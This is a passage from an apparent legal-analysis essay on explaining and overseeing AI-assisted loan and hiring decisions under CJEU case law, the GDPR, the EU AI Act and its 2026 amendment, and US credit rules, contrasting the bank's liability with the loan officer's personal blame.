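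The officer's case is different because her bank runs the model itself. The bank is responsible for both the score and the refusal, so it cannot say that another company holds the information. It could argue that the refusal is not automated, since the officer is free to overrule the recommendation. The applicant could reply that a score that plays a determining role is already a decision, whoever signs afterwards. The CJEU did not rule on this arrangement, but its reasoning suggests that a signature would give little protection to a bank whose officers almost never disagree with the model.

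These rules may change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process after disagreement delayed a vote.

### The explanation that an applicant is owed

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a dispute over a phone contract in which the court had to decide what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. She asked how the agency had reached that assessment.

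The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. As the CJEU records, the Austrian court found clear signs that this information was untrue. The information indicated that she had very good credit, but the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by that court thought that, to check the company's account, she needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

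The CJEU said the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm alone is not enough. It could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

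The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A letter giving plausible reasons would not meet that requirement if something else had produced the score. A SHAP list is harder to judge because explanation methods often disagree. Counterfactuals are easier to check because a regulator can run the model again with the changed figure.

The applicant receives this explanation after the refusal, too late to help the officer avoid a mistake. But a bank that can accurately explain the refusal to him could have shown her the same explanation before she decided. If it did, she would have less excuse for missing a problem; otherwise, the bank would have to explain why it withheld the explanation from her.

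### Oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The GDPR protects people who are the subject of decisions. The EU's AI Act adds rules about the people who oversee the systems. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing loan applications and analysing CVs (Euronews, 2025). These requirements therefore cover both the loan officer's work and Herbert's.

| Article | Who must do what | Applies to lending and hiring from |
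|---|---|---|
| 14 | The developer must build the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer must assign suitable people to oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with some doubt |

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the developer to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation. Because the developer owes this duty to the overseer, this provision is the closest the law comes to giving the officer an explanation before she acts.

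The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements resemble the conditions Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight. A bank that gave the officer sixty files a day might struggle to show that it was supporting her. However, a bank that follows existing financial rules on internal governance is treated as meeting the article's duty to monitor a system.

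In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the developer, although the deployer controls many of the causes of the bias, such as working conditions. They doubt that regulators can easily enforce such a duty, and ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They suggest that the technical standards that accompany the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

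Their criticism fits the experience of the Polish job centres. A warning on the screen would not have given the clerks more time or made them less afraid of their supervisors. It could even have helped their employer blame them for accepting a wrong result, since they would have been warned against accepting results too readily.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, also weakened a duty on companies. They previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Now they must only take measures to support that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level. The bank may have met this duty even if its officer does not know that models can discriminate through proxies.

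The same amendment makes bias testing easier. Developers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as data on sexual orientation, in exceptional cases and under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias. Most of them don't have to do this, but a director who buys a hiring system without testing it will find it harder to say that the law prevented her.

The amendment also postponed Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to December 2027, so no bank has to comply with them for its lending model until then. If a developer put a system on the market before that date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore use an older model for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so this exemption would not cover a future version of the Polish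 program after that date.

*Article 86*, in the Commission's text, is more directly relevant to a refused applicant. It lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies only if the decision rests on a high-risk system's output and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

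The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify lending models as high-risk are postponed to December 2027. The amendment does not settle whether Article 86 covers lending models before then. A bank could argue that it does not yet use a high-risk system in the legal sense, and the applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes his case.

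A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that the new right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar one. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. But it could matter a great deal when a human actually makes the decision. The GDPR gives a right to an explanation only for automated decisions, so a bank whose officer weighs each case carefully may not have to provide one. Article 86 has no such condition, so the bank would have to tell the applicant what part the model played, which would also reveal much about what the officer did.

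AI agents fit Article 14 less easily. Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal, in which a person does more of the oversight before the agent starts, is compatible with the article. A regulator might accept this for an agent that sorts email, but it would be harder to accept for one that refuses loans all day and sends the loan officer a summary in the evening. The refusals would reach applicants before the officer had a chance to disregard them.

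### The refused loan under American and European rules

Neither American nor EU law gives people a general right to a loan. If a bank in good faith refuses a loan because its model wrongly predicts that the applicant will default, the error alone does not make the refusal unlawful. The applicant has to show that the bank discriminated, used wrong data, or failed to explain its decision properly.

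In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and religion. Regulation B, which implements it, entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. The bank may not say merely that his score was too low. It must give the factors it actually considered or scored, much as the CJEU requires. The bank can cite the length of the loan and the small savings if those are why the officer refused. But if something else in the file worried her, copying the model's list into the letter would be wrong, even if the list accurately describes the model.

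In the EU, the bank must keep accurate data and be able to show that it does. If the score counts as an automated decision, the bank must also qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions and explain to the applicant how it used his data. If another company had calculated the score, as SCHUFA did, these duties could fall on that company. A developer that only sold the bank the software will have duties under the AI Act from December 2027, and the bank may have a claim against it under their contract. The applicant, however, would usually find it hard to recover the cost of a lost loan from the developer.

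Most of these duties fall on organisations. The officer's mistakes can make her bank liable, and the bank can discipline her, but an applicant would normally bring a claim against the bank rather than her. Her position is quite unlike that of the New York lawyers, who had a personal duty to the court, or of a doctor, whom a patient can sue for negligence.

The legal result can therefore differ sharply from what she deserves, as three versions of the case show.

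| What went wrong | What the officer deserves | What the law is likely to require |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error in the savings figure that nobody at the branch could see | No blame | The bank must correct the figure in the EU, and in the US give its true reasons, which may expose the error |
| The figure looked odd and she let it pass | Some blame | Much the same from the bank, and usually nothing from her beyond discipline at work |
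| The reasons on her screen were false | No blame, if she had good grounds to trust them | The bank may have broken US or EU rules by passing those reasons on to the applicant |

The bank's duties are nearly the same in the first two versions, although her conduct is much worse in the second. In the third, the bank may be liable even though nobody there knew the reasons were false. Lawmakers can have good grounds for such rules. The bank chose the model, can test it and can afford to compensate people, while an applicant cannot find out which employee was careless. None of these grounds depends on anyone at the bank being a worse person or having made a worse choice.

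For the same reason, an officer who faces no penalty may still have done wrong. If the bank pays the applicant the 1,000 euros that the refusal cost him, he has no further claim to money. But if the officer noticed the odd figure and said nothing, she still owes him an honest account of that, though no rule discussed here requires her to give one.
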